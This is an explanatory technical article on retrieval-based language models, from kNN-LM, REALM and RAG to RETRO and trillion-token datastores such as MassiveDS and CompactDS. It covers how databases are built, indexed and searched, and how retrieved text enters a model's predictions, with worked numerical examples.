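# Language models that retrieve from trillion-token databases: how they work and what they change for capability and control

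## What it means for a language model to retrieve from a database

A retrieval-based language model searches an external database of documents as it writes, and the passages it finds affect the words it produces next. An ordinary language model relies only on the numerical parameters it learned in training and the text the user has typed. Researchers also call the database a datastore, an index, a knowledge base or a non-parametric memory. Between 2019 and 2024, the largest databases used in research grew from a few billion words of Wikipedia to more than a trillion words and word fragments from web pages, books, news and computer code.

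### How facts get into the weights

In the narrow technical sense, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the opening "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and a very low probability to "of". To write text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. The units are in fact tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token, while a 12-word German title in the same textbook comes to 27 tokens.

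A neural network computes the probabilities. It is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters or, more loosely, weights. A model's size is its number of weights, which ranges from under a billion to many trillions in current models. Developers train these models on trillions to tens of trillions of tokens.

During training, a program feeds the network real text and checks, at each position, what probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is large for a confident wrong guess and close to zero for a confident right one. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats these steps many times. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

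Learning to predict text teaches a network very different things. To complete "The room wasn't just big it was", it needs a sense of how English adjectives scale. "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic, and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires a fact about literary history. Jurafsky and Martin use these sentences to show how much a model can learn from prediction alone. The important point for retrieval is that training handles them all alike, with the same penalty and the same weights, and sets aside no part of the network for the names of authors.

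A model's knowledge in the weights, which the papers call its parametric knowledge, is what it can state with retrieval switched off. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *REALM*, their paper on an early Google retrieval system, that it is hard to determine which facts a network stores, or where. They added that because a network's size limits its storage, a developer who wants it to cover more facts must train a bigger one, which is slow and expensive. In results they cited, making a model named T5 roughly fifty times larger raised its score on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, only from 27.0 to 34.5 percent.

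### Perplexity and bits per byte

Much of the evidence on retrieval is a score of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a test document asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and continues "Darwin wrote it." The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits this reply into four tokens, including the full stop. The model gives the four correct tokens probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The penalty for each token is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so the penalties are 3, 2, 2 and 1 bits, for a total of 8 bits, or an average of 2 bits per token.

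Perplexity is 2 raised to that average:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p over all tokens) = 2² = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

The trouble with perplexity is that it depends on the tokenizer. Another tokenizer might cut the same reply into eight smaller tokens. If the second model also spends 8 bits on the whole reply, its average is 1 bit per token and its perplexity is 2. It looks twice as good and has predicted nothing better. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it. "Darwin wrote it." takes 16 bytes, so both models score 8/16 = 0.5. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the conversion in general form:

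bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

The score also measures how far the model's predictions could compress the text. A byte is 8 bits, so at 0.5 bits per byte, a program could use those predictions to store the text in a sixteenth of its original space.

Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, though many researchers treat it as wholly independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested this on untrained models that gave every token in their vocabulary the same probability. The models' scores still differed, because a larger vocabulary cuts text into fewer tokens but makes each token harder to guess, and the two effects don't cancel out. On English web text, the score is best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Vocabulary size isn't the only factor, since two published tokenizers with equally large vocabularies differed by 0.88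 bits per byte.

Tokenizer differences cause limited problems for retrieval research, because the most informative experiments compare the same model with and without a database, or two models that share a tokenizer. Comparisons between models from different laboratories deserve more suspicion. Better prediction also does not guarantee more correct answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 trained models with different tokenizers and found that bits per byte accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in score on each of four benchmarks.

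### One question, without a database and with one

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which gave retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) its name, includes the test question "Who is the President of Peru?"

When a user asks a language model without a database who the president of Peru is, the network takes in the question as tokens and computes probabilities for the next token. The program appends the most probable one, which begins a name, and repeats the process until the name is complete. The name depends on the training text. Martín Vizcarra succeeded Pedro Pablo Kuczynski as president in March 2018. If nearly all the training text about Peru predates that month, the weights will favour Kuczynski until someone trains the model further. The user gets no document to check the name against.

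Before a model can retrieve from a database to answer questions, its operators cut their documents into chunks, short runs of text that the system stores and fetches as units. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A separate, smaller network then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. This network has learned to give related texts similar lists, even when they share few words.

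When the question comes in, the system computes an embedding for it too and looks for the chunks with the closest embeddings, called its nearest neighbours. Suppose each embedding had two numbers instead of several hundred. The question might be at (0.9, 0.1), a chunk on the Peruvian presidency at (0.8, 0.2) and a chunk on Peruvian cooking at (0.1, 0.9). The squared distance from the question is 0.02 to the first chunk and 1.28 to the second, so the system fetches the first. Some systems instead compare embeddings by their inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. A higher score then means a closer match. The first chunk scores 0.74 and the second 0.18, so the system still fetches the first. The retriever is the component that turns a query into an embedding and returns the closest entries.

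Lewis and colleagues attached each fetched chunk to the question and ran a generator with 400 million weights on the combined text. The name of the president is then part of the input, and predicting a name that appears a few lines above is much easier than producing it from the weights alone. As Jurafsky and Martin point out about prompts in general, new input changes the context and the network's intermediate values but not its weights.

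Since the retriever may fetch the wrong chunk, the system does not stake everything on one. It takes the best five or ten and averages the resulting predictions, giving more influence to chunks that match the question better:

p(answer | question) = sum over chunks of p(chunk | question) × p(answer | question, chunk)

Guu and colleagues, whose system uses the same formula, give an example of how much retrieval can change a prediction. Their model has to fill in the word "Fermat" in a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with straightedge and compass "because 3 is a ___ prime". A comparable model without retrieval gave the word a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁴. Given a passage on 257, another Fermat prime, their model gave it a probability of nearly 1, and the average over all the passages it had fetched was 0.129. On the scale of the previous section, the loss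 on the word fell from about 46 bits to 3. Guu and colleagues chose this example to show the method at its best, so it illustrates the mechanism but not the typical gain.

A better test of where the answers come from is to change the database without changing the model. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders whose office had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and built two databases, one from Wikipedia as it stood in each of those months. Their system named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 database, and 68 percent of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 database. When the years didn't match, accuracy fell to 12 percent for the 2016 leaders and 4 percent for the 2018 leaders. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the changes in its answers came from the database.

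They did not follow it completely. On Natural Questions, the same system still correctly answered 11.8 percent of the questions for which no retrieved chunk contained the answer. A system that could only copy answers from the chunks would have scored zero on those questions, so at least some of the correct answers presumably came from the model's weights. A retrieval-based model therefore has two stores of knowledge, its weights and its database, and we can't tell from a correct answer alone which one supplied it.

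### From Wikipedia to trillions of tokens

*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first of the modern systems, kNN-LM (for "k nearest neighbours"), which works one token at a time. It takes an existing language model and stores, for each of roughly three billion tokens of English Wikipedia, an embedding of the text that came before it. To predict the next token, it finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one, notes which token followed each, and blends that tally with the model's own probabilities. A model trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59 (lower is better), and the same design trained on all three billion reached 15.17. The model trained on 100 million tokens did better still, at 13.73, when it could look up the three billion tokens without training on them. Khandelwal and colleagues found that retrieval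 helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

Two systems from 2020, REALM and RAG, retrieved passages instead of single tokens. REALM trained the retriever and the language model together, rewarding the retriever for finding passages that made missing words easier to predict. RAG combined a pretrained retriever with a pretrained generator, then fine-tuned both on question answering and similar tasks. Both searched Wikipedia, a few billion tokens of text, which was split into 13 million passages for REALM and 21 million for RAG.

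DeepMind made the jump in scale with RETRO, the Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) describe in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. Its database held 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion at evaluation. They stored the text in chunks of 64 tokens, which requires far fewer embeddings than one per token, and gave the model special layers to take in the retrieved text.

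Outsiders could not easily build on RETRO because its database was proprietary. Its developers had used the full database only to measure text prediction and had used Wikipedia for question answering, as Shao, He and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*. Shao and colleagues assembled an alternative, MassiveDS, with 1.4 trillion tokens, and released the text, the embeddings and the index that makes them searchable. About 1.2 trillion of the tokens are general web pages, and the rest are books, scientific papers, code and other specialised sources. Their system places the retrieved passages in the model's prompt, so it works with ordinary language models not designed for retrieval.

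Borgeaud and colleagues observed that extra weights improve a language model by letting it do more computing on each token and by giving it more room to memorise its training text. In an ordinary model, a developer who only wants to store more facts also has to increase the computation on every token. Borgeaud and colleagues designed RETRO to "decouple" the two effects, leaving the computing to the network and much of the memorising to a database that can grow without making the network larger.

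They achieved this in one direction, by giving RETRO an external memory. But its training text and database came from the same collection, so its weights could still memorise that text. With retrieval switched off, the model predicted text almost as well as an ordinary model. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, treat the division between weights and database as something to design. They note that developers normally train on all available text, which implicitly assumes that all of it belongs in the weights. A developer could instead train on part of a corpus and keep the rest for lookup.

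Whether retrieving from a large database is worthwhile depends on how much model size and training it can replace, and for which tasks. It also depends on how much control operators gain by keeping knowledge in a database. Lewis and colleagues stressed that people can read and rewrite the text in a database, which nobody can do with a list of weights. Borgeaud and colleagues suggested that operators could delete private text from the database, update it with little computation, filter out passages that provoke toxic output, and inspect what the model had retrieved. They also warned that a model with access to its whole training set can copy private text from it. All of these measures act on the database, so the weights keep whatever the model learned in training.

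## Building and searching a trillion-token database

Developers build a trillion-token database by collecting text, removing duplicates, splitting what remains into chunks, computing an embedding for each chunk and indexing the embeddings. For each query, the system searches the index and, in some designs, reranks the results with a slower, more accurate model.

### Collecting the text and removing duplicates

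RETRO's source collection, MassiveText, holds about 5 trillion tokens, of which 3.4 trillion come from books. For the database they used at evaluation, Borgeaud and colleagues took all the web pages, news, Wikipedia articles and code but only 4 percent of the books, which brought the total down to 1.75 trillion. Shao and colleagues built MassiveDS from public datasets in eight domains:

| Domain | Contents | Billion tokens |
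|---|---|---|
| General web | Common Crawl snapshots from 2019 to 2023, and C4, a cleaned crawl | 1,191.7 |
| Science | Open-access papers and preprints | 97.7 |
| Code | GitHub | 52.8 |
| Encyclopedia | Wikipedia, in two versions | 31.9 |
| Books | Various genres | 26.3 |
| Forums | Stack Exchange | 20.2 |
| Mathematics | Web pages, theorems and proofs | 14.1 |
| Biomedicine | PubMed articles | 6.5 |

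Web text contains many copies. They do more harm in a database than in training data, because three near-identical passages take up three places in the search results but provide only as much information as one. To find near-copies, a program lists every run of 13 consecutive words in each document, then divides the number of runs that two documents share by the number of distinct runs across both. Shao and colleagues counted two documents as duplicates if the result was at least 80 percent.

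Even a less demanding method of removing duplicates, which mainly catches exact copies, would have needed 1.5 TB of memory and 933 processor-hours to check all of MassiveDS. The researchers who built MassiveDS therefore removed duplicates only from the results of each search. Without this step, accuracy on Natural Questions levelled off sooner as the database grew. They also dropped chunks of fewer than 13 words, because the retriever tended to return fragments that echoed the question but didn't help to answer it.

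### Chunks, embeddings and storage

In RETRO, an older Google language model called BERT turns each 64-token chunk into an embedding, which serves as its search key. Under each key, the database stores the chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. MassiveDS uses longer chunks, of up to 256 words, and a retriever called Contriever, which has 177 million weights. Longer chunks reduce the number of keys, but each embedding then represents more text.

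The number of keys largely determines how much storage a database needs. RETRO's full database comes to 1,792 billion tokens in the count that Borgeaud and colleagues used for this calculation:

1,792 billion tokens ÷ 64 tokens per chunk = 28 billion keys

The database takes up 93 TB, or about 3,300 bytes per key. kNN-LM needs an embedding of 1,024 numbers for every token. Borgeaud and colleagues put this at 15 TB for the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. RETRO's database has 448 times as many tokens, so kNN-LM would need

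15 TB × 448 = 6,720 TB

or 6.7 petabytes, about 72 times as much as RETRO.

### Searching without comparing every entry

The simplest index is a flat one, in which the system compares the query with every embedding. With two billion embeddings of 768 numbers each, one query takes about 1.5 trillion multiplications. Shao and colleagues still used a flat index for MassiveDS because it always finds the closest entries and their experiments didn't need quick answers. Graphics processors have made exact search practical for medium-sized collections. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a paper on web search, estimates that encoding a query and comparing it with 201 million embeddings takes 3.9 milliseconds of processor time.

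To search billions of entries, most systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which saves time and memory at the risk of missing some of the closest entries. One common form combines clustering with compression.

Clustering reduces the number of comparisons. Before any query comes in, a program sorts the embeddings into clusters of similar ones and records the centre of each cluster. Suppose it sorts two billion embeddings into 50,000 clusters of 40,000 each. The system compares a query with the 50,000 centres, picks the 250 closest, and compares the query with the 10 million embeddings in those clusters, skipping 99.5 percent of the database. The search misses the nearest neighbour when it lies just over the border of a cluster that the system didn't search.

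Compression makes the embeddings small enough to keep in memory. Product quantization cuts each embedding into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of its closest match in a table of typical pieces. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for CompactDS, a database of 1.9 billion chunks. Each embedding has 768 numbers and takes up 3,072 bytes. Cutting it into 256 pieces of three numbers and storing one byte per piece reduces it to 256 bytes. The index then fits into 456 GB of memory, while the full embeddings would need more than 5 TB.

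Another approach links each embedding to some of its neighbours, forming a graph, and follows the links toward the query. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DS SERVE*, used a program called DiskANN to search the CompactDS text this way and found it more accurate than clustering with compression. Most of the graph stays on disk, so a single machine with about 200 GB of memory can run the system. The largest commercial systems also rely on disks. *UBASE* (2026) describes search clusters at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that hold nearly a trillion embeddings in petabytes of storage because keeping them all in memory would cost too much.

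Approximate search misses some entries. According to *Octen-WebGR*, compressed indexes of 100 million web documents take up 6 to 13 GB but return the exact nearest neighbour for 88 to 91 percent of queries. A miss often has little effect on the answer because the second-nearest chunk is just as useful. When Lyu and colleagues compressed their index to 125 GB, a quarter of its original size, a model's average score on five benchmarks fell from 55.1 to 54.1, compared with 48.3 without retrieval.

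RETRO searches its database with ScaNN, an approximate search library whose search time grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. Each query takes 10 milliseconds, and the model needs only one per 64 tokens when generating text, so the delay is negligible.

A network processes text much faster in training than when it writes, so searching during training would slow it down. RETRO's training covered about 200 million sequences of 32 chunks each, or 6.4 billion searches. Run one after another at 10 milliseconds each, they would take two years. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore looked up the neighbours of every training chunk in advance and saved them with the training data. This was possible because they never updated BERT, so the embeddings and the neighbours stayed the same. REALM's retriever kept changing during training, so its developers had to recompute the embeddings periodically,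 which is impractical for a database of RETRO's size. Borgeaud and colleagues also removed neighbours from the document that the model was training on, since these could contain the text it had to predict.

### One index for many databases

Shao and colleagues compared databases of many sizes and compositions without building a separate index for each, which would have meant embedding much of the same text repeatedly. They embedded all of MassiveDS once, retrieved the best 1,000 chunks for each test question, and then filtered and subsampled only those chunks. This cut the computation by more than a factor of ten.

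This shortcut gives almost exactly the same results as building the smaller databases. To simulate a database a tenth of the size, the program keeps each chunk with a probability of 0.1. Models in these experiments read the three best chunks. If the program keeps at least three of the top 1,000 chunks, the best three of those are also the best three kept from the whole database. Even for a database a hundredth of the size, where it keeps ten of the 1,000 on average, the probability of keeping at least three is 99.73 percent.

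They also compared MassiveDS with its individual sources, using Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. On TriviaQA, the model scored 64.1 percent without retrieval, 72.9 percent with the best single source, a copy of Wikipedia, and 77.0 percent with MassiveDS. On Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia, MassiveDS only matched Wikipedia, at 34.6 percent. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, books alone did slightly better than MassiveDS, 39.8 percent against 39.4.

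A broad database therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, even though most of it is irrelevant to any given question. The retriever tends to find the right domain by itself. For medical questions, scientific papers made up a larger share of the results than of the database.

### Reranking and the chunks that search overlooks

A system computes each chunk's embedding before it has seen any questions, so the same list of numbers has to work for every question. A cross-encoder is a model that reads the question and a chunk together and scores how well they match. It is usually more accurate than comparing embeddings, but it has to run once for every question-chunk pair, so it can only rerank a shortlist.

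Shao and colleagues used a small cross-encoder to rerank the top 500 chunks for each question and kept the best three, which improved accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. To see how much more reranking could help, they also tried a reranker that had access to the correct answer and moved chunks containing it to the top. It did considerably better, because the 500 chunks often included useful ones that the cross-encoder had not ranked in the top three.

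Lyu and colleagues measured a similar gap. For each question, they took 100 retrieved chunks and selected the three that most increased Llama 3.1 8B's probability of giving the right answer. They tested the model on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and AGI Eval (a collection of standardised exams).

| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval | 55.0 |
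| Llama 3.1 8B with the best real retrieval | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with chunks selected using the answer | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B without retrieval | 70.1 |

The 71.2 is probably too optimistic as a target, because with 100 chunks to choose from, some will push the model toward the right option by luck.

To test how much of the loss came from approximate search, Lyu and colleagues also re-sorted the top 1,000 candidates by exact distance, using full, uncompressed embeddings. With embeddings from the same retriever, the average across their five benchmarks barely changed, from 53.8 to 53.6. With embeddings from GritLM, a much larger model, it rose to 55.1, so better embeddings helped more than exact distances did.

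### What a single embedding can represent

Some failures may come from using one embedding per text at all. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers, or dimensions, an embedding needs if some query is to exist for every possible group of k documents out of n. They required a margin, so that small errors wouldn't change the results: each document in the group must score at least 2γ higher than any document outside it. They proved that the number of dimensions d must satisfy

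d ≥ log C(n, k) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k documents. Each group needs its own query embedding, and the margin forces any two of these to lie at least 2γ apart. The embeddings all have length 1, so they lie on a sphere, which in d dimensions has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d points at that spacing. If there are more groups than that, at least one has no query that retrieves it with the required margin.

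With a billion documents and γ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 17 dimensions for groups of two, 713 for groups of 100 and 6,177 for groups of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions. Real requirements are higher. When Weller and colleagues adjusted embeddings directly to fit the correct answers, with no language involved, they needed more than 18 dimensions to retrieve every pair out of 100 documents, compared with the formula's minimum of 4.

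Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents about what various people like and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct documents from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20 percent of the correct documents into their top 100 results. BM25, a decades-old method based on matching words, found almost all of them. But when the researchers replaced the items in a smaller version of the test with synonyms, BM25's score fell by almost 90 percent.

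Later papers dispute that too few dimensions caused these failures. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older result that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to rank any k documents first. Ranking LIMIT's pairs first therefore takes only 5 dimensions, and the models that failed have 1,024 or more. But the result guarantees only the order of the documents, and the differences in score can be minuscule.

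In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) took the margin into account and proved that, for n documents, a number of dimensions proportional to k × log n is enough to get close to the largest possible margin. Going from a million documents to a trillion only doubles the number of dimensions, which helps explain how embeddings with about 1,000 dimensions can serve databases with billions of entries.

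Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced much of the problem to the query embeddings. They kept the document embeddings of 20 test collections fixed and used the correct answers to calculate a near-ideal query embedding for each question. On nearly all the collections, these query embeddings retrieved at least 95 percent of the relevant documents. Real query encoders, the networks that embed the questions, rarely reached 50 percent. After training on some of LIMIT's questions, one encoder retrieved every correct document for those questions but only 6.8 percent of the correct documents for the rest.

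The 95 percent result shows that the embeddings had enough dimensions, but not that an encoder could learn to do as well, because it is fairly easy to calculate a query that singles out a few documents once you know which ones they are.

Wikum and colleagues also proved that good queries can be very hard to learn. They constructed an artificial task in which the correct documents depend on whether a query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. A small network can perform this task perfectly, but learning it takes exponentially many steps if the learner has access only to averages over the training data. A learner with access to individual examples solves it quickly.

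The number of dimensions may still matter when embeddings are small. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on product search that tested embeddings with up to 384 dimensions, attributes 40.2 percent of 500 failed searches to too few dimensions.

Another option is to give each document several embeddings, often one per token. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proved that on some tasks a single embedding must grow exponentially to rank the documents correctly, while a set of embeddings of moderate total size is enough. In the experiments by Wikum and colleagues, a model of this type found 99.8 percent of the correct documents for LIMIT questions it hadn't trained on. But kNN-LM is impractical for trillions of tokens because it stores an embedding for every token, so at this scale multi-embedding models are probably more useful for reranking.

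### Size or quality

Lyu and colleagues built CompactDS on the hypothesis that retrieval doesn't need most web text. They cut a web crawl from 894 billion words to 172 billion using filters from language-model training, including a classifier that scores pages for educational value. They then added books, Wikipedia, papers, mathematics, code, forums and educational texts from scanned PDFs, bringing the total to 380 billion words.

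On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 76.3 percent across four subject groups with CompactDS and 74.6 percent with MassiveDS. CompactDS needed about 0.5 TB of memory, while MassiveDS needed 12.4 TB. The much smaller database did at least as well on this test, but filtering may not be the whole reason, because CompactDS also contains sources that MassiveDS lacks. The educational texts alone raised the model's average on the five benchmarks from 48.3 to 51.3, while the filtered web crawl raised it to 50.0. Shao and colleagues had found that simple quality filters made little difference to MassiveDS, perhaps because the creators of its datasets had already applied similar ones.

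Using a variety of sources also helped. Mathematics was the best single source, with an average score of 51.6, and all the sources together reached 52.2. Scores fell when Lyu and colleagues removed four of the least useful sources, including a drop of 1.8 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

A larger database still helps with some tasks. RETRO kept getting better at predicting text as its database grew from 4 billion tokens to 1.7 trillion, and models answered trivia questions better with larger versions of MassiveDS. A filter for educational value could remove the only page that mentions an obscure fact, and the main benchmarks for CompactDS probably wouldn't reveal the loss, because they consist of exams and mathematics problems.

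Lyu and colleagues also compared CompactDS with Google Search, which covers far more text. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.1 with CompactDS and 51.3 with Google, although the Google results suffered because the researchers' software couldn't open some pages. With QwQ 32B, a stronger reasoning model, the two were about equal. Google's advantage was in PDFs such as lecture notes and problem-set solutions, which are rare in web crawls. On GPQA, the 8B model scored 34.6 percent with only the PDFs from Google's results and 31.9 percent with the web pages as well.

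## How retrieved text enters the model

Systems differ in where they add retrieved text to the model's computation. kNN-LM adds it at the end, by mixing a tally of retrieved tokens into the network's finished prediction. RETRO adds it in the middle, through extra layers that read the retrieved chunks. Most current systems add it at the start, as passages in the prompt. The choice determines how much the model processes the retrieved text and whether developers have to retrain the model.

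### Mixing two predictions: kNN-LM

kNN-LM doesn't change the network at all. In its last layer, the network has condensed the text so far, x, into a list of 1,024 numbers, f(x). The database holds a list of the same kind, k, for every stored context, together with the token v that came next. The system finds the 1,024 stored contexts closest to f(x), gives each a weight that shrinks with its squared distance d, and adds up the weights for each possible next token y:

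p_kNN(y | x) = [sum of exp(−d(k, f(x))) over neighbours with v = y] ÷ [the same sum over all neighbours]

A token that follows none of the retrieved contexts gets a probability of zero. The system then mixes this result with the network's own prediction, p_LM:

p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the retrieved tokens count.

Suppose the text so far is "Charles Dickens was born in". The network gives "London" a probability of 0.5 and "Portsmouth", the correct answer, only 0.1. The search returns three contexts. "Portsmouth" follows the closest, at a squared distance of 1, while "Portsmouth" and "London" follow the other two, both at a squared distance of 2. The weights are exp(−1) = 0.368 and twice exp(−2) = 0.135, for a total of 0.638, so

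p_kNN(Portsmouth) = (0.368 + 0.135) ÷ 0.638 = 0.788

and "London" gets the remaining 0.212. With λ = 0.25, the final probabilities are

p(Portsmouth) = 0.25 × 0.788 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.272

p(London) = 0.25 × 0.212 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.428

Retrieval has nearly tripled the probability of the right answer, "Portsmouth", but "London" is still more likely. With λ = 0.65, "Portsmouth" would have a probability of 0.547 and "London" 0.313.

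Khandelwal and colleagues tuned λ on held-out text. The best value was 0.25 when the database contained the Wikipedia articles the model had trained on. Retrieval still lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, so the network had not fully absorbed its own training text. The best value was 0.65 when a model trained on Wikipedia predicted books using a database of books. Perplexity fell from 34.84 to 20.47, although a model trained on books reached 11.89 without retrieval.

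The system has to search once for every token. With a database of only 103 million entries, Khandelwal and colleagues needed about 25 minutes to process 250,000 tokens of held-out text, or roughly 6 milliseconds per token. At trillions of tokens, storage is an even greater obstacle.

When the correct token follows none of the retrieved contexts, the formula lowers its probability to 1 − λ times what the network gave it, which adds 0.415 bits to the loss at λ = 0.25. A successful search reduces the loss by 1.4 bits in the Dickens example, so a minority of large gains can outweigh many small losses in the average. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found this pattern in a small GPT-2 model, where retrieval lowered perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6 but improved the prediction of only 42 percent of tokens.

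In the same study, three English teachers and editors compared passages that the model had written with and without retrieval, and they preferred the version without retrieval 51 percent of the time. Retrieval also became less reliable as a passage grew longer, probably because the queries came from the model's own writing rather than human text. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) proposes setting λ separately for each token, which would avoid some of the losses.

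The network also never processes the retrieved text, and adjusting λ can't fix that. The system only averages the network's prediction with one from the neighbours. A stored passage that implies the answer but doesn't have it as the next token is no help. Borgeaud and colleagues saw this as a limit on how well such a model can reason about retrieved text, and they designed RETRO to process the text inside the network.

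### Reading neighbours inside the network: RETRO

RETRO is a modified transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position and updates it in each layer. Each layer has a self-attention step, in which a position collects information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. The model uses the final list at a position to predict the next token. In some layers, RETRO adds a step called chunked cross-attention, in which a position collects information from retrieved text.

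Borgeaud and colleagues illustrate the method with a sequence of 12 tokens, split into three chunks of four. Suppose each word is one token and the chunks are "Beavers live near rivers", "and build dams from" and "mud, sticks and stones". Once the first chunk is complete, the system uses it as a query to search the database. Each result contains the matching chunk, called the neighbour, and its continuation, the text that came next in the original document. One result might be the neighbour "Beavers live beside streams" with the continuation "where they build dams". The continuation often resembles what the model is about to write. In this example, the system fetches two such results for each chunk.

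The positions then read the retrieved text as follows:

| Position | Retrieved text it reads | Token it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | None | 2 to 4 |
| 4 to 7 | Results for chunk 1 | 5 to 8 |
| 8 to 11 | Results for chunk 2 | 9 to 12 |
| 12 | Results for chunk 3 | 13, if the text continues |

The reading groups are shifted by one position from the chunks because the list at position 4 produces the prediction for token 5. The first chunk is complete at position 4, so the model can use that chunk's search results for this prediction.

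If position 2 could read the results for chunk 1 during training, the model could copy token 3, "near", instead of learning to predict it. The query that produced those results already contained "near", so the results would probably contain it too. RETRO prevents this by using a chunk's results only to predict tokens after that chunk. It also excludes neighbours from the same document, because they could contain those later tokens.

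For a sequence X with l chunks of m tokens each, RETRO's log-likelihood is

log p(X) = Σ (u = 1 to l) Σ (i = 1 to m) log p( x₍ᵤ₋₁₎ₘ₊ᵢ | all earlier tokens, Ret(C₁), …, Ret(Cᵤ₋₁) )

Here Cᵤ is chunk u and Ret(Cᵤ) is the text retrieved for it. In the toy case, the second token of the third chunk is token (3 − 1) × 4 + 2 = 10. Its probability depends on tokens 1 to 9 and on the retrieved results for chunks 1 and 2. The model predicts token 10 at position 9, which attends directly only to the retrieved results for chunk 2. Information from the results for chunk 1 reaches position 9 through self-attention, because positions 4 to 7 have already attended to those results.

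A small transformer called the encoder processes the retrieved text before the main network reads it. The encoder has two layers and about 19 million weights, whatever the size of the main network. Because the retrieved text is already complete, the encoder can use the text both before and after each token to encode it. It also uses the chunk that prompted the search, so it can encode the same passage differently for different queries.

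In the cross-attention step, a position with the list h compares itself with every encoded token y₁, y₂, … in its search results:

score for yₜ = (yₜK) · (hQ)

K and Q are tables of numbers that the model learns in training. The model turns the scores into positive weights aₜ that add up to 1, using the same exponential formula that kNN-LM applies to distances. It then adds the weighted sum a₁y₁V + a₂y₂V + … to h, where V is another learned table. The prediction can therefore use any part of the retrieved text, and later layers can process the added information.

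In the full-size system, each sequence has 2,048 tokens, split into 32 chunks of 64. The model trains with two retrieved neighbours per chunk, and each neighbour and its continuation are also 64 tokens each. Every third layer includes cross-attention, starting with the sixth, so the smallest model has it in layers 6, 9 and 12 and the largest has it in nine of its 32 layers. The additions increase the number of weights by 30 percent in the smallest model, from 132 million to 172 million, and by 8 percent in the largest, from 7.0 billion to 7.5 billion.

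RETRO processes a lot of retrieved text with little computation. It retrieves two 128-token results for each of 32 chunks, or 8,192 tokens in total. Putting them all in the prompt would make the input five times as long. RETRO passes them through two small layers instead of the whole network, and each position attends to only 256 of them. The computation needed to process the retrieved text grows in proportion to the amount of text.

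Borgeaud and colleagues compared the two designs by adding each to the same base model and giving it the same Wikipedia database. Perplexity on a Wikipedia test set was 22.96 without retrieval, 19.54 with kNN-LM and 18.97 with RETRO. RETRO's advantage over kNN-LM was modest, but it needed only about 60 million database keys, compared with 4 billion for kNN-LM.

RETRO searches with complete 64-token chunks, but a user's question is often shorter than that, so the model would start its answer before it could search. For question answering, Borgeaud and colleagues added padding before the question so that the word "answer:" fell at the end of the first chunk. The model read 20 passages through cross-attention and answered 45.5 percent of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 30.4 percent for a similar model without retrieval. Fusion-in-Decoder, an earlier system built for answering questions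 from passages, scored 51.4 percent. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that RETRO didn't rely enough on its encoder.

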